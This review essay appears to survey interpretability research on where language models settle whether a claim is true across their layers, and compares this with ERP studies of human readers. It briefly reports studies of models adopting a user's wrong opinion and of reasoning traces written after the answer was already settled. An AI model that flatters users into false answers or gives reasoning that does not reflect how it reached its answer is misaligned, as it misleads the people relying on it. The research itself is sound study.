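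At each layer, Marín subtracted the state for the question alone from the state for each answer. The two resulting vectors had nearly the same average length at every layer, but their directions diverged. Their cosine similarity fell from 1.00 at the embedding layer to between 0.65 and 0.80 at intermediate depth, then partly recovered by the final layer. Probes that distinguished right answers from wrong ones reached their highest accuracy, 74% to 85%, at 21% to 52% of the model's depth, and lost 7 to 12 percentage points by the final layer.

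The logit lens gave a different picture in late layers. Marín used it to calculate

κ = P(right answer) / (P(right answer) + P(wrong answer))

at the answer's own position, so that 0.5 means no preference. After a right answer, κ ended between 0.72 and 0.93. After a wrong answer, it fell as low as 0.08 in three of the models, which makes the wrong answer about 11.5 times as probable as the right one. One could interpret this as active suppression of the correct answer, and Marín does call the distance below 0.5 the "suppression depth".

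There is a simpler explanation. At the answer's position, the lens estimates which word follows the answer, and this estimate may partly reflect the word the model has just processed. A model that merely tended to repeat the last word would have a high κ after a right answer and a low κ after a wrong one, even if it had no knowledge of the facts. In Gemma 2 2B, where both values come from the final layer, they are 0.93 and 0.08, about equally far from 1 and 0. Marín accepts that the model may be conforming to the word forced on it and proposes a third run with an unrelated word of similar frequency. If the lens favours that word just as strongly, the low κ is not caused by the answer being wrong.

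The separation of directions has a similar problem, because the two answers are different words and their states would differ even if the model did not represent which one was right. The averages also include 52 neutral questions, which Marín wrote as a control because choosing between their answers requires no specialist facts.

The comparison may not be between two single words. Different words have different embeddings, so their cosine similarity at the embedding layer should be well below 1.00. Marín's sample answers are also whole sentences, such as "Drive. You need the car at the car wash." If the states came from the full stops that end such sentences, the embeddings would match, and the later separation could reflect any difference in wording between the two answers.

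Marín also searched for a deciding layer by copying the state from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. The average effect was near zero at all depths in LLaMA-2-13B, and small and highly variable in Mistral 7B. Marín considers this consistent with a process distributed over many layers, but does not rule out a single site that the patches missed.

However, if the two runs differ only in their last token, patching in the last token's state from the right-answer run has to succeed at every layer. The states at all earlier positions are already identical, because attention only reads backwards, so after the patch the rest of the computation is the same as in the right-answer run. The null result therefore suggests either a fault in the patch or answers longer than one token, and is not evidence that the verdict is distributed. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2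 1.6B, because patching recovered the right answer at every layer, but that is roughly what the described design predicts. The model's average recovery on one group of questions was 1.38, where 1 is full recovery, so something was wrong there too.

Comparing the same question with and without a misleading opinion gives a cleaner test of suppression. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions, for example "I believe the right answer is B". Seven models adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed no clear preference up to layer 10, with or without the opinion. Between layers 16 and 19, the model came to prefer the right answer when there was no opinion and the user's answer when there was one. The full next-token probabilities for the two prompts differed most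 around layer 23.

With the opinion present, no layer showed a strong preference for the right answer. On this evidence, the opinion prevents the preference from forming, so later layers have nothing to suppress. But the model might still hold the right answer in a form that the lens can't show.

### Classifying the path across layers

If the assessment builds up over layers, a detector that reads all of them should do better than a probe on one. *Truth as a Trajectory* tested this on nine sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. For each candidate answer, the researchers recorded the change that every layer made at every token:

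d(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ+1) − h(t, ℓ)

where h(t, ℓ) is the state over token t at layer ℓ. A 20-token text in a 32-layer model gives 640 such vectors. They arranged these token by token, from the lowest layer to the highest, and trained an LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict whether the answer was correct.

The classifier's advantage appeared on question sets it had not been trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, gave an average accuracy of 79.3% on the other eight sets, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer. Across the eight sets used for training, the gain on unfamiliar questions ranged from 0.8 to 11.7 points. On new questions from the training set, the linear probe was more accurate in three of the eight cases.

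An LSTM has millions of weights and a linear probe has a few thousand, so part of the gain could come from using a larger classifier. Restricted versions help to separate the causes. The figures are average accuracies on the other eight sets, after training on ARC-Challenge or its easier companion, ARC-Easy:

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
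| Linear probe on the middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| LSTM, middle layer only, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| LSTM, all layers, last token only | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Network that ignores order, all layers and tokens | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| LSTM, all layers and tokens | 79.3% | 76.3% |

On a single layer, the LSTM was no better than the linear probe, so its size alone doesn't explain the gain. Access to all the layers helps, and after training on ARC-Easy it accounts for nearly all the improvement. Reading the changes in order also helps. But the network that ignores order also can't tell which layer or token a change came from, so its lower accuracy doesn't prove that the shape of the path carries information.

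Nor does the result rule out a deciding layer. Suppose that the verdict forms at layer 12 for one set of questions and at layer 20 for another. A probe fixed at layer 16 could do poorly on both, while a classifier with access to every layer could find each signal, even though each verdict formed in one place. The labels also mark which answer is correct, so the classifier may be detecting how well an answer fits its question. (Averaging separate probes over layers is a simpler way to use several depths, and matters mostly for monitors.)

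### What a single deciding layer would look like

Copying a whole state from one run to another can't identify a deciding layer, because the state includes the contributions of all earlier layers. Suppose layers 11 to 20 each contribute a tenth of the verdict, and the model answers TRUE when more than half of the contributions support it. Copying the state after layer 16 from a true statement's run into a false statement's run brings over six tenths and flips the answer to TRUE, while copying it after layer 15 brings over only five tenths and leaves the answer unchanged. Layer 16 would look decisive even though it contributed no more than any of the other nine.

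A better test would copy only what one layer adds. If the decision happens at layer 16, inserting that layer's contribution from the true statement's run into the false statement's run should change the answer to TRUE, and the reverse swap should change it to FALSE. Changing earlier layers could also flip the answer, because they supply the facts to be compared, but this should have no effect once researchers hold layer 16's contribution fixed. If an earlier change still alters the answer, some of the information is bypassing that layer.

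If a single layer settles the verdict, the model should also be unable to reach one without that layer. Factual recall often fails this requirement. Hochman and colleagues found backup paths for about four facts in five. Their method could test whether judging a claim has similar backups by using statements instead of incomplete sentences.

Researchers would need to plot these effects for each claim separately, because averages can hide sudden changes. If ten claims each switch abruptly, one at every layer from 11 to 20, the average rises by ten percentage points per layer and the process looks gradual. A sharp change in the average is good evidence that most items switch at nearly the same depth. The best candidate for a sudden switch in the recall experiments is therefore the entity's takeover in Qwen2.5-3B, which occurred at layer 32 at every threshold. But Agarwal patched whole states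 at every second layer, so the result shows when the answer has reached the last position, not which layer put it there.

A deciding layer might also exist for only one kind of claim. The signals for sums and counts appear late, which makes one layer for all claims unlikely. A question that requires several facts in sequence could have a different deciding layer for each step.

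## Whether inference steps run in order through the layers

The truth signal for sums and counts appears at later layers than the signal for simple facts. The simplest explanation is that judging such claims takes several steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Since a layer can only use the output of earlier layers, every extra step should move the verdict to a later layer. Most tests of this idea use questions that chain two or more remembered facts, and nearly all require the model to produce an answer. Judging an answer already stated in the text may take fewer steps, so the results apply only partly to truth verdicts.

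### Two facts in a chain

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to combine two facts. The first step, or hop, leads from the song to John Lennon. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity, because the text never names him but the second hop depends on him. That hop leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If the steps run in order, the forward pass should go like this:

1. Early layers recall Lennon over the word "Imagine".
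2. Attention in the middle layers carries this result to the final "is".
3. Later layers recall Lennon's spouse and raise the score of "Yoko".

The model could also skip Lennon. If its training texts often mention Imagine and Yoko Ono together, it may have learned a direct association between them.

A model judging the finished claim "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is Yoko Ono" could take a further shortcut. It could look up the performer at "Imagine" and Ono's husband at "Ono", then check whether they are the same person. The two lookups happen at different positions, so they can use the same layers. The verdict would then need only enough layers for one lookup and a comparison, although the claim combines two facts.

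### Where each hop resolved

The best-known evidence for ordered steps comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024). They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models. To exclude direct associations, they dropped any question a model still answered when part of it was removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

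They decoded entities with Patchscopes, a method that turns an internal state into text. It uses a second prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the saved state at "Imagine" and let the model continue. If the model wrote "John Lennon", they counted the bridge entity as present at the layer where they had saved the state. The table gives the average first layer at which this worked.

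| Model | Layers | Bridge over "Imagine" | Answer over "is" | Bridge when the model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 6.3 |

On questions answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared 4 to 9 layers before the answer in every model. In Llama-3-8B, information first moved from the song title to the last word at layer 10 on average, which is between the two hops. But the researchers could decode the bridge entity in only 46% to 75% of these cases. The averages don't cover the rest, where the model may have reached the answer another way.

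Biran and colleagues also explain why a model can store both facts and still fail. A transformer stores facts in the weights of particular layers. If Lennon's spouse can be retrieved only in layers up to 15, but Lennon doesn't reach the last position until layer 17, the second lookup comes too late. The table supports this explanation only weakly. The bridge entity appeared later in failed cases in four of the six models, by 0.2 to 3 layers, and slightly earlier in the other two.

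Back-patching gives stronger evidence that the steps run in order. Biran and colleagues saved a state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the early layers could process a partly finished result. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and position. The measure is generous, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Still, the corrections show that many failures happen because a result arrives too late in the layers, since the model already has the facts.

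### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to longer chains. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops, and two models, GPT-J-6B and Llama-3-8B. They analysed questions that a model answered correctly, both as a whole and fact by fact. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where the last column counts only questions in which both entities could be decoded:

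| Hops | First bridge entity, over the subject | Answer, over the last word | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 | 70% |

The two-hop averages agree with the earlier work, but the order was reversed in more than a third of individual two-hop questions. With four hops, the answer came before the intermediate entities even on average. This could not happen if the model had to find each entity from the previous one.

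The four-hop average is not robust, though. States from early layers often produce nearly random text, which can contain a common country or city by chance. When Liu and colleagues discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. GPT-J didn't show this reversal on average, with the first bridge entity appearing at layer 5.4 and the four-hop answer at layer 9.5.

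An early answer also matters only if the model uses it. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting states and copied them one at a time into a normal run. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing early-layer states at the last few words had a larger effect than disturbing the subject, especially on longer chains. In Llama-3-8B, which showed the clearest reversal, disturbing those states had a much smaller effect than disturbing the subject, so it depended less than GPT-J on early states at the end of the question.

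Their alternative account is that early MLP layers recall many associated facts at once, including possible answers, and attention in later layers picks out what fits the question. The model can reach an answer by several routes, and leaving out the minor ones gives

P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ + P(direct) · d

where pᵢ is the chance of getting hop i right and d is the chance that direct recall gives the right answer. Suppose that the stepwise route has a weight of 0.8 and each hop succeeds 80% of the time, while the direct route has a weight of 0.2 and succeeds half the time. With two hops, the direct route supplies 16% of the correct answers. With four hops it supplies 23%, because the stepwise route fails more often. Some of the rise in reversals could therefore come from studying only correct answers. Biran and colleagues, by contrast, had tried to filter out direct routes,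 which may be why their results look more orderly.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025), a study of whole layers, also gives evidence against a strict sequence. It found no evidence that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 use more of their depth to combine intermediate results when a question requires more inference steps. Layers in a small model best matched layers at the same relative depth in a larger one, which suggests that deeper models spread similar computations over more layers.

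### Where a small trained model begins the second hop

Nobody can check everything a commercial model was trained on, so direct associations are hard to rule out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this by training an 8-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Each two-hop question was a starting entity followed by two relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only 95% of the facts.

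The logit lens showed a high probability for the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5. The probability of the answer rose at the second relation after that layer. The second hop thus began about where the first ended, as the ordered account predicts.

The model could answer new questions if it had practised the second fact in two-hop questions. If it had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training continued. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the upper layers, which never learned to look up those facts from a bridge entity. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A linear formula predicted the last layer's state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

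Looping the layers largely solved the problem. The researchers made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model ran the same four layers twice. Any fact the model can look up on the first run is also available on the second. Accuracy reached 0.97 when only the second fact had not appeared in a two-hop question before, and 0.84 when neither fact had. A Llama-style version reached 0.83 and 0.54.

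But looping may not be enough under ordinary training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained models to predict every token, as language models normally do. They then gave the models questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example, a stricter test than a new fact about a familiar entity. A standard and a looped transformer both answered almost none of them. Passing the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding helped, but when the model trained on every token, accuracy rose and then declined.

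The best causal evidence for ordered steps also comes from looped models. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studied models that run the same four layers repeatedly to follow chains of stored facts. The bridge entities became decodable in the order of the chain. In a model trained with six loops, replacing the part of one state that encoded the current entity changed the next entities and the final answer to match the new chain. When the replacement encoded the same entity but came from a chain with different earlier relations, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. This shows that transformers can follow a chain one step at a time, at least when their training consists of such chains.

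The same work gives a reason not to treat depth as a count of inference steps. Massoli and colleagues trained small models to remember facts about invented people, such as their employers. In models without loops, half of the information readable at the end was readable by 65% of depth when there were 20,000 people, but not until 92% when there were 100,000, even though the question still took a single lookup. Training looped models to answer correctly after every loop made nearly all the information readable after the first loop. Storing more facts can therefore delay recall, and a change in training can make it happen earlier.

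### Arithmetic in the later layers

Arithmetic is a more basic problem for the ordered-steps explanation. The claim "37 + 15 = 52" contains one operation and no intermediate result, but its truth signal also comes late.

Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama-3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", a few attention heads each copy one number or the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers work out the result. When they replaced the outputs of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later MLPs were enough to keep accuracy high.

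The researchers could match 91% of the most important units to simple rules about the numbers. Together, such rules can produce an exact result without a step-by-step procedure. In a simplified example, three rules each raise the scores of certain results: those from 150 to 180, those ending in 8, and those below 160. Only 158 satisfies all three. The rules can apply in any order because each adds to the same scores.

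The steps still have some order, because attention has to bring the two numbers together before the model can add them, and units that respond to only one of the numbers often supply information that later layers use. But a single operation already occupies much of the second half of the network. For single sums, the late signal reflects where the model does arithmetic, and a chain of dependent steps isn't needed to explain it. These prompts never contained two operations, so they can't show whether a model checking "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" finds 52 before 48.

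Models can judge a sum without using this machinery. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that small models often just compare two copies of a stated result. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one attention head in layer 12 attends strongly from a digit to its counterpart in the other copy when the two match. When both copies had the same wrong number, inserting the activity of six such heads from a prompt where the copies differed largely controlled whether the model flagged the error.

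### How many steps fit into one pass

Current models can still handle only a few inference steps without writing them down. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models of up to 2.8 trillion parameters with written reasoning switched off. On chains of facts from memory, the three models reported in detail correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they could recall every fact in the chains.

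When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, the same models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. This difference fits the idea that models can identify the bridge entity too late, after the layers that store the next fact. Attention can read a fact from the prompt at any layer, but a fact stored in the weights may be accessible only at some layers. However, the model also doesn't have to recall facts that are in the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

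*ImplicitHop* also includes a judging task. The model is given the connections in a network of 50 to 60 points and must judge whether one point is exactly k steps from another. Accuracy was 93% to 100% for one step but 49% to 56% for three, which is close to chance. Judging therefore had the same limit as answering. But this task is harder than checking a stated chain, because "exactly" means the model also has to rule out shorter paths.

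Two-hop reasoning also takes a lot of training to emerge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that gives the birth years of three people and links three others to them through statements that two people were born in the same year. The model then has to give the birth year of one of the linked people. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage over guessing.

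### Moving the steps into written text

Written reasoning gets around the limit on depth. Once a model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", Lennon's name is part of the input, so the next pass can process it from the first layer and only a one-hop question remains. Back-patching does something similar by copying a single hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one.

A model may settle on its answer before its text states it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had already stated that answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 92% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1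 on a set of knowledge questions to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

Li and colleagues found that the internal signal was hardly changing in 58% of the mismatches they detected, and they interpret the text at those steps as written after the model had committed to an answer. An intervention supports this, since cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, so the text that followed was mostly unnecessary. But the signal tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had firmly settled on a wrong answer would count as uncommitted.

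Across layers, the probability of the correct answer was near chance early on, rose through the middle and often jumped near the end. To test whether this signal affects the output, the researchers changed the state along the answer token's direction:

h′ = h − α(h·d)d

Here d has length 1, so α = 1 removes the component along d entirely. They also tried α = 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. At α = 10, the intervention reverses the component and makes it nine times as large. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the intervention changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of planning problems, with the strongest effect in late layers. Since d comes from the unembedding matrix, which produces the final scores, a strong effect near the end is expected and is weak evidence that the model settles on its answer there.

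*When Does a Language Model Commit?* points to an earlier band of layers. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly Qwen3-4B-Instruct preferred "yes" or "no" while it was still writing its lines about the sum of four numbers. They trained probes on all 36 layers to predict this preference, and those around layers 20 to 22, or 56% to 61% of depth, did best. At layer 21, predicted and actual preferences correlated at 0.955. This band probably comes before the late jump partly because a trained probe can detect a preference before it takes the form of a likely next word. The task also differs, since the model may have written down part of the sum by the time its preference becomes stable. Layer 21 therefore doesn't show how deep the whole calculation would have to go in a single pass.

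## When human readers detect a false claim

Psychologists timed people's reactions to false claims long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. Electrodes on the scalp let them follow the response to a single word in steps of a few milliseconds, though they can't copy a state from one brain into another. If people resembled the models, they would notice false facts early and faulty inferences late. The recordings only partly support this prediction, mainly because the best-known early response is not specific to falsehood.

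### What the electrodes measure

Active neurons produce electric fields, and electrodes on the scalp pick up the resulting changes in voltage. Unrelated activity hides the response to any single word, so researchers average over many words. The result is an event-related potential, or ERP. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016), in *Is there a difference between stripy journeys and stripy ladybirds*, worked roughly like this:

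1. Participants read sentences one word at a time, with a new word every 600 milliseconds (ms), while 70 electrodes recorded the voltage 256 times a second.
2. The researchers cut out the stretch of recording around the critical word and subtracted the average voltage of the 100 ms before it.
3. They corrected for blinks and discarded badly distorted stretches.
4. They averaged the rest separately for each type of sentence.

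Averaging works because the response repeats from trial to trial and the unrelated activity does not. Suppose the voltage on trial i is

xᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t)

where s is the response and nᵢ is random noise. Averaging N trials leaves s unchanged and divides the typical size of the noise by √N. Noise of 10 microvolts shrinks to about 1.6 over 40 sentences, and to about 0.3 if the researchers also average over 30 people. That is small enough to reveal an effect of two or three microvolts. The price is that an ERP describes a type of sentence and can't show when one reader judged one claim.

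Mankowitz (2023) points out in *Category Mistakes Electrified* that the electrodes register only large groups of neurons that are active together and suitably aligned. They may miss important processes, so finding no effect is weak evidence that nothing happened. Researchers also have to assume that a change in polarity or in location on the scalp means a different process, while a change in size means more or less of the same one.

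They name the recurring peaks, or components, mostly after their polarity and timing. Three matter most here:

| Component | Usual time after the word | What tends to enlarge it | Proposed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| N400 | 250–550 ms, peaking near 400 ms | A word that is unexpected or fits poorly | Effort of retrieving the word's meaning, or of fitting it into the context |
| P600 | Around 600 ms and later | Grammatical errors, some violations of meaning or usage | Reanalysis, integration or inference |
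| P3b | Roughly 220–500 ms, as part of the P300 | In reasoning tasks, a conclusion that follows from the premises | A satisfied expectation, or an update of working memory |

The N400 first came to light with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". Nearly every content word produces one, so the effect of interest is always the difference between two conditions. It doesn't require nonsense. Mankowitz gives the example of a bill that is due at the end of the "hour" instead of the "month", which is odd but perfectly possible. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, add that the N400 grows with a word's surprisal:

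surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding context)

A word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Language models learn by reducing surprisal. Since false continuations of a sentence are usually less probable than true ones, a larger N400 after a false word doesn't show that the reader has judged the sentence false.

The later components are no easier to interpret. An anomaly doesn't always produce a P600. In one experiment in *Going the Extra Mile*, anomalous words enlarged the N400 but had no detectable effect on the P600. Some researchers link the P3b to confirmed expectations, and others link it to failed ones.

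### Yellow, white and sour trains

Hagoort and colleagues ran the standard experiment on facts in 2004 to test whether readers work out what a sentence means before comparing it with what they know about the world. Thirty participants read Dutch sentences in three versions. "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded" is true, as most Dutch people know. With "white" instead of "yellow", the sentence is false but makes sense, since trains can be white. With "sour", it is anomalous, because sourness applies to food, not trains. If readers work out meaning first, "sour" should disturb them earlier than "white" does.

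Both words produced a larger N400 than "yellow" between 300 and 550 ms. The effect was slightly larger for "sour", but the two effects had the same scalp distribution and their onsets did not differ significantly. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers combine word meaning and world knowledge at the same time, starting about 300 ms after the word appears. On this account, noticing that a sentence is untrue takes no longer than noticing that it is nonsense. Brain scans of people reading the same material showed that both kinds of violation increased activity in the left inferior prefrontal cortex.

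Hagoort and colleagues found that false and anomalous words did differ in their effects on brain oscillations. Gamma oscillations, here at 35 to 45 cycles per second, became stronger only after false words, between 400 and 600 ms. Theta oscillations, at 4 to 7 cycles per second, became stronger in all three conditions, but most after anomalous words. The gamma response seemed to peak later than the N400, so Hagoort and colleagues suggested that it reflects the brain keeping a record, after integration, of what went wrong.

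These rhythms can't show which problem the brain registered first. The analysis compared the recording with short waves about seven cycles long. Such a wave lasts less than a fifth of a second at 40 cycles per second, but 1.4 seconds at 5 cycles per second, which is far longer than the timing differences being studied.

The equal timing of the N400 effects is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dudschig and colleagues note that the N400's peak hardly moves in time, whatever the violation, so two processes that differ in speed could produce peaks at the same moment. Some of the sentences, such as "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited Germany", also had only one plausible ending. Replacing "Germany" with either "Vietnam" or "gravity" violates the same strong expectation, and the resulting N400 could mask any difference between a false ending and a meaningless one.

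### Whether nonsense registers before falsehood

"Yellow", "white" and "sour" are also different words, so they might produce different responses whatever the sentence. Dudschig and colleagues removed this problem by keeping the critical word the same and changing the subject. They used German sentences meaning that zebras are stripy (true), that trousers are stripy (true of some trousers), that ladybirds are stripy (false) or that journeys are stripy (anomalous).

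The N400 was smallest for the true sentences and largest for the anomalous ones. It was in between for the false and partly true sentences, with no difference between the two. This counts against treating the N400 as a detector of falsehood, although readers may have taken "Trousers are stripy" as a claim about trousers in general and rejected it.

Whether the anomaly registered first depended on how the researchers measured time:

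| Measure | Anomalous | False | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the N400, by area | 407 ms | 402 ms | No difference |
| Time when the response reaches half its own peak | 322 ms | 321 ms | No difference |
| First reliable difference from true sentences | 310 ms | 390 ms | Anomaly 80 ms earlier |
| Time when the response reaches a fixed 2 microvolts | Earlier | Later | Significant difference |

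The last two measures make the larger effect look earlier. Suppose two responses both begin at 300 ms and rise steadily for 100 ms, one to 4 microvolts and the other to 2.5. Both reach half their own peak at 350 ms, but the larger one passes 2 microvolts at 350 ms and the smaller one at 380 ms. Dudschig and colleagues introduced the fixed criterion because they thought it would handle differences in size better, but it doesn't remove the problem. They advise caution about their own result and leave open whether linguistic knowledge comes first.

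*From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds* (Martin, Garcia and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger gap. The 200 ms in the title is the delay between noticing nonsense and noticing falsehood, not the total time the brain takes to detect falsehood. Eighteen English speakers read sentences such as "In a jewellery store one can buy bracelets and rings", with "croissants" as the false version and "brains" as the anomalous one. The contexts allowed many endings, and only about 9% of people given the beginning of a sentence came up with the correct word used in the experiment. Afterwards, the participants rated each true or false sentence as true, false or unknown to them, and the researchers sorted the recordings by these ratings.

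Brain responses to anomalous words began to differ from responses to correct words at 150 ms, while responses to false words began to differ only at about 350 ms. The early difference was in the P2, a positive peak that was smaller after anomalous words but unaffected by false ones. Martin and colleagues argue that this early difference was not just the start of the N400, because it had a different distribution over the scalp and the sizes of the two components were uncorrelated.

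The P2 was also smaller for sentences whose truth the participant didn't know, which doesn't fit a simple sequence in which readers check meaning first and truth later. Those sentences made sense, so if the P2 only reflected whether a sentence was nonsense, it should have been as large for them as for true sentences. Martin and colleagues suggest that the P2 also reflects an inability to check whether a sentence is plausible. This condition had only about 11 usable trials per person, so the result is inconclusive.

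Across the three experiments, the timing of the first effect varied more for anomalies (150 to 310 ms) than for false words (about 300 to 390 ms). None of the experiments required participants to judge truth while they were reading.

### Negation separates truth from association

All the false sentences so far are affirmative, so the false word is also the less expected one. Fischler and colleagues had separated the two in 1983 by adding "not":

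| Sentence | Is it true? | Are the nouns related? | N400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | No | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | No | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | Yes | No | Larger |

The N400 followed the third column, not the second, even though participants were judging whether each sentence was true. Truth probes trained on affirmative statements make a similar mistake in the early layers of language models.

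People confirm true affirmative sentences faster than they reject false ones, but they reject false negative sentences, such as "A sparrow is not a bird", faster than they confirm true ones, such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by Clark and Chase that accounts for this. The reader starts with the answer "true", compares the sentence with the facts piece by piece, and reverses the answer at every mismatch. A true affirmative needs no reversal, a false affirmative needs one for its content, a false negative needs one for the "not", and a true negative needs both. Critics objected that the model describes what people do after they have understood a sentence. But people were also faster with false negatives than with true ones in an experiment where they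 only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture.

The simplest explanation of Fischler's result is that readers associate sparrows with birds, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Haase and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of word association by choosing two words from the same category, as in "George Clooney is (not) an actor" and "George Clooney is (not) a singer". False affirmatives still produced a larger N400 than true ones. Among negated sentences, the true ones produced the larger N400, but the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that readers had only partly taken the negation into account at this stage.

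Readers do seem to take a "not" into account when it has a purpose. Few people would say that a sparrow is not a vehicle, because nobody thinks it is one. Nieuwland and Kuperberg used sentences such as "With proper equipment, scuba diving isn't very dangerous", where the opening words make the denial natural. False versions of these sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones, with or without the negation. When the context gave no reason for the "not", true and false negated sentences produced similar N400s, both larger than that of true affirmative ones. In a follow-up, Nieuwland controlled how predictable the critical word was. Truth had the same effect in affirmative and negated sentences when the word was highly predictable, but the old pattern returned when it was not.

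In the sentence about scuba diving, "dangerous" is both the true ending and the expected one, so the negation may only have changed which word the reader predicted. The result therefore doesn't yet prove that the N400 can depend on whether a sentence is true. Even changing the prediction would require the reader to process "not" in time. But more time alone doesn't seem to be enough, because in another experiment that Haase and colleagues describe, the negation came at the start ("It is not true that zebras are stripy") and still had no effect on the N400.

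Predictability can't be the full explanation either. Rück and colleagues showed people pairs of coloured shapes with sentences such as "The circle is not white", so long-standing associations couldn't help. People responded faster to true affirmatives than to false ones, but truth made no clear difference for negated sentences, even when the final word was easy to predict. The study measured response times rather than brain potentials, so the results may reflect a later stage of processing.

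The results differ again for spoken language. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* reports that incongruous words in affirmative sentences produced an N400 and then a P600. In sentences with "not", there was no N400 effect, only a positivity in the P600 time window.

The clearest late response to truth itself comes from an experiment by Wiswede and colleagues, as summarised by Haase and colleagues. One group judged whether sentences were true, while the other judged whether a second sentence was identical to the first. In both groups the N400 followed the mismatch between words, as in Fischler's experiment. Only the group that judged truth showed a further negative response to false sentences, between 500 and 800 ms for affirmative sentences and between 800 and 1,000 ms for negated ones. This delay would be expected if readers have to process the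 negation before they can judge truth. Wiswede and colleagues concluded that people check truth only when they have a reason to, but this conclusion rests on the absence of the later response in the second group.

Rück and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning in this field. Some researchers assume that readers process negation immediately and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect it and test whether readers process negation immediately, so the same recording can support opposite conclusions.

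### Conclusions that readers can see coming

The most direct evidence about inferences comes from arguments with a conditional. In modus ponens, for example, someone who accepts that a car will start if its driver turns the key, and then learns that the driver has turned it, can conclude that the car starts. *Aristotle Meets Zeno* (Papageorgiou, Stachtea and colleagues, 2016) summarises an experiment in which Bonnefond and Van der Henst found a pronounced P3b when the conclusion was valid, but not when it was invalid. They took the P3b as a sign of a satisfied expectation. If so, the participants had drawn the conclusion before they saw it.

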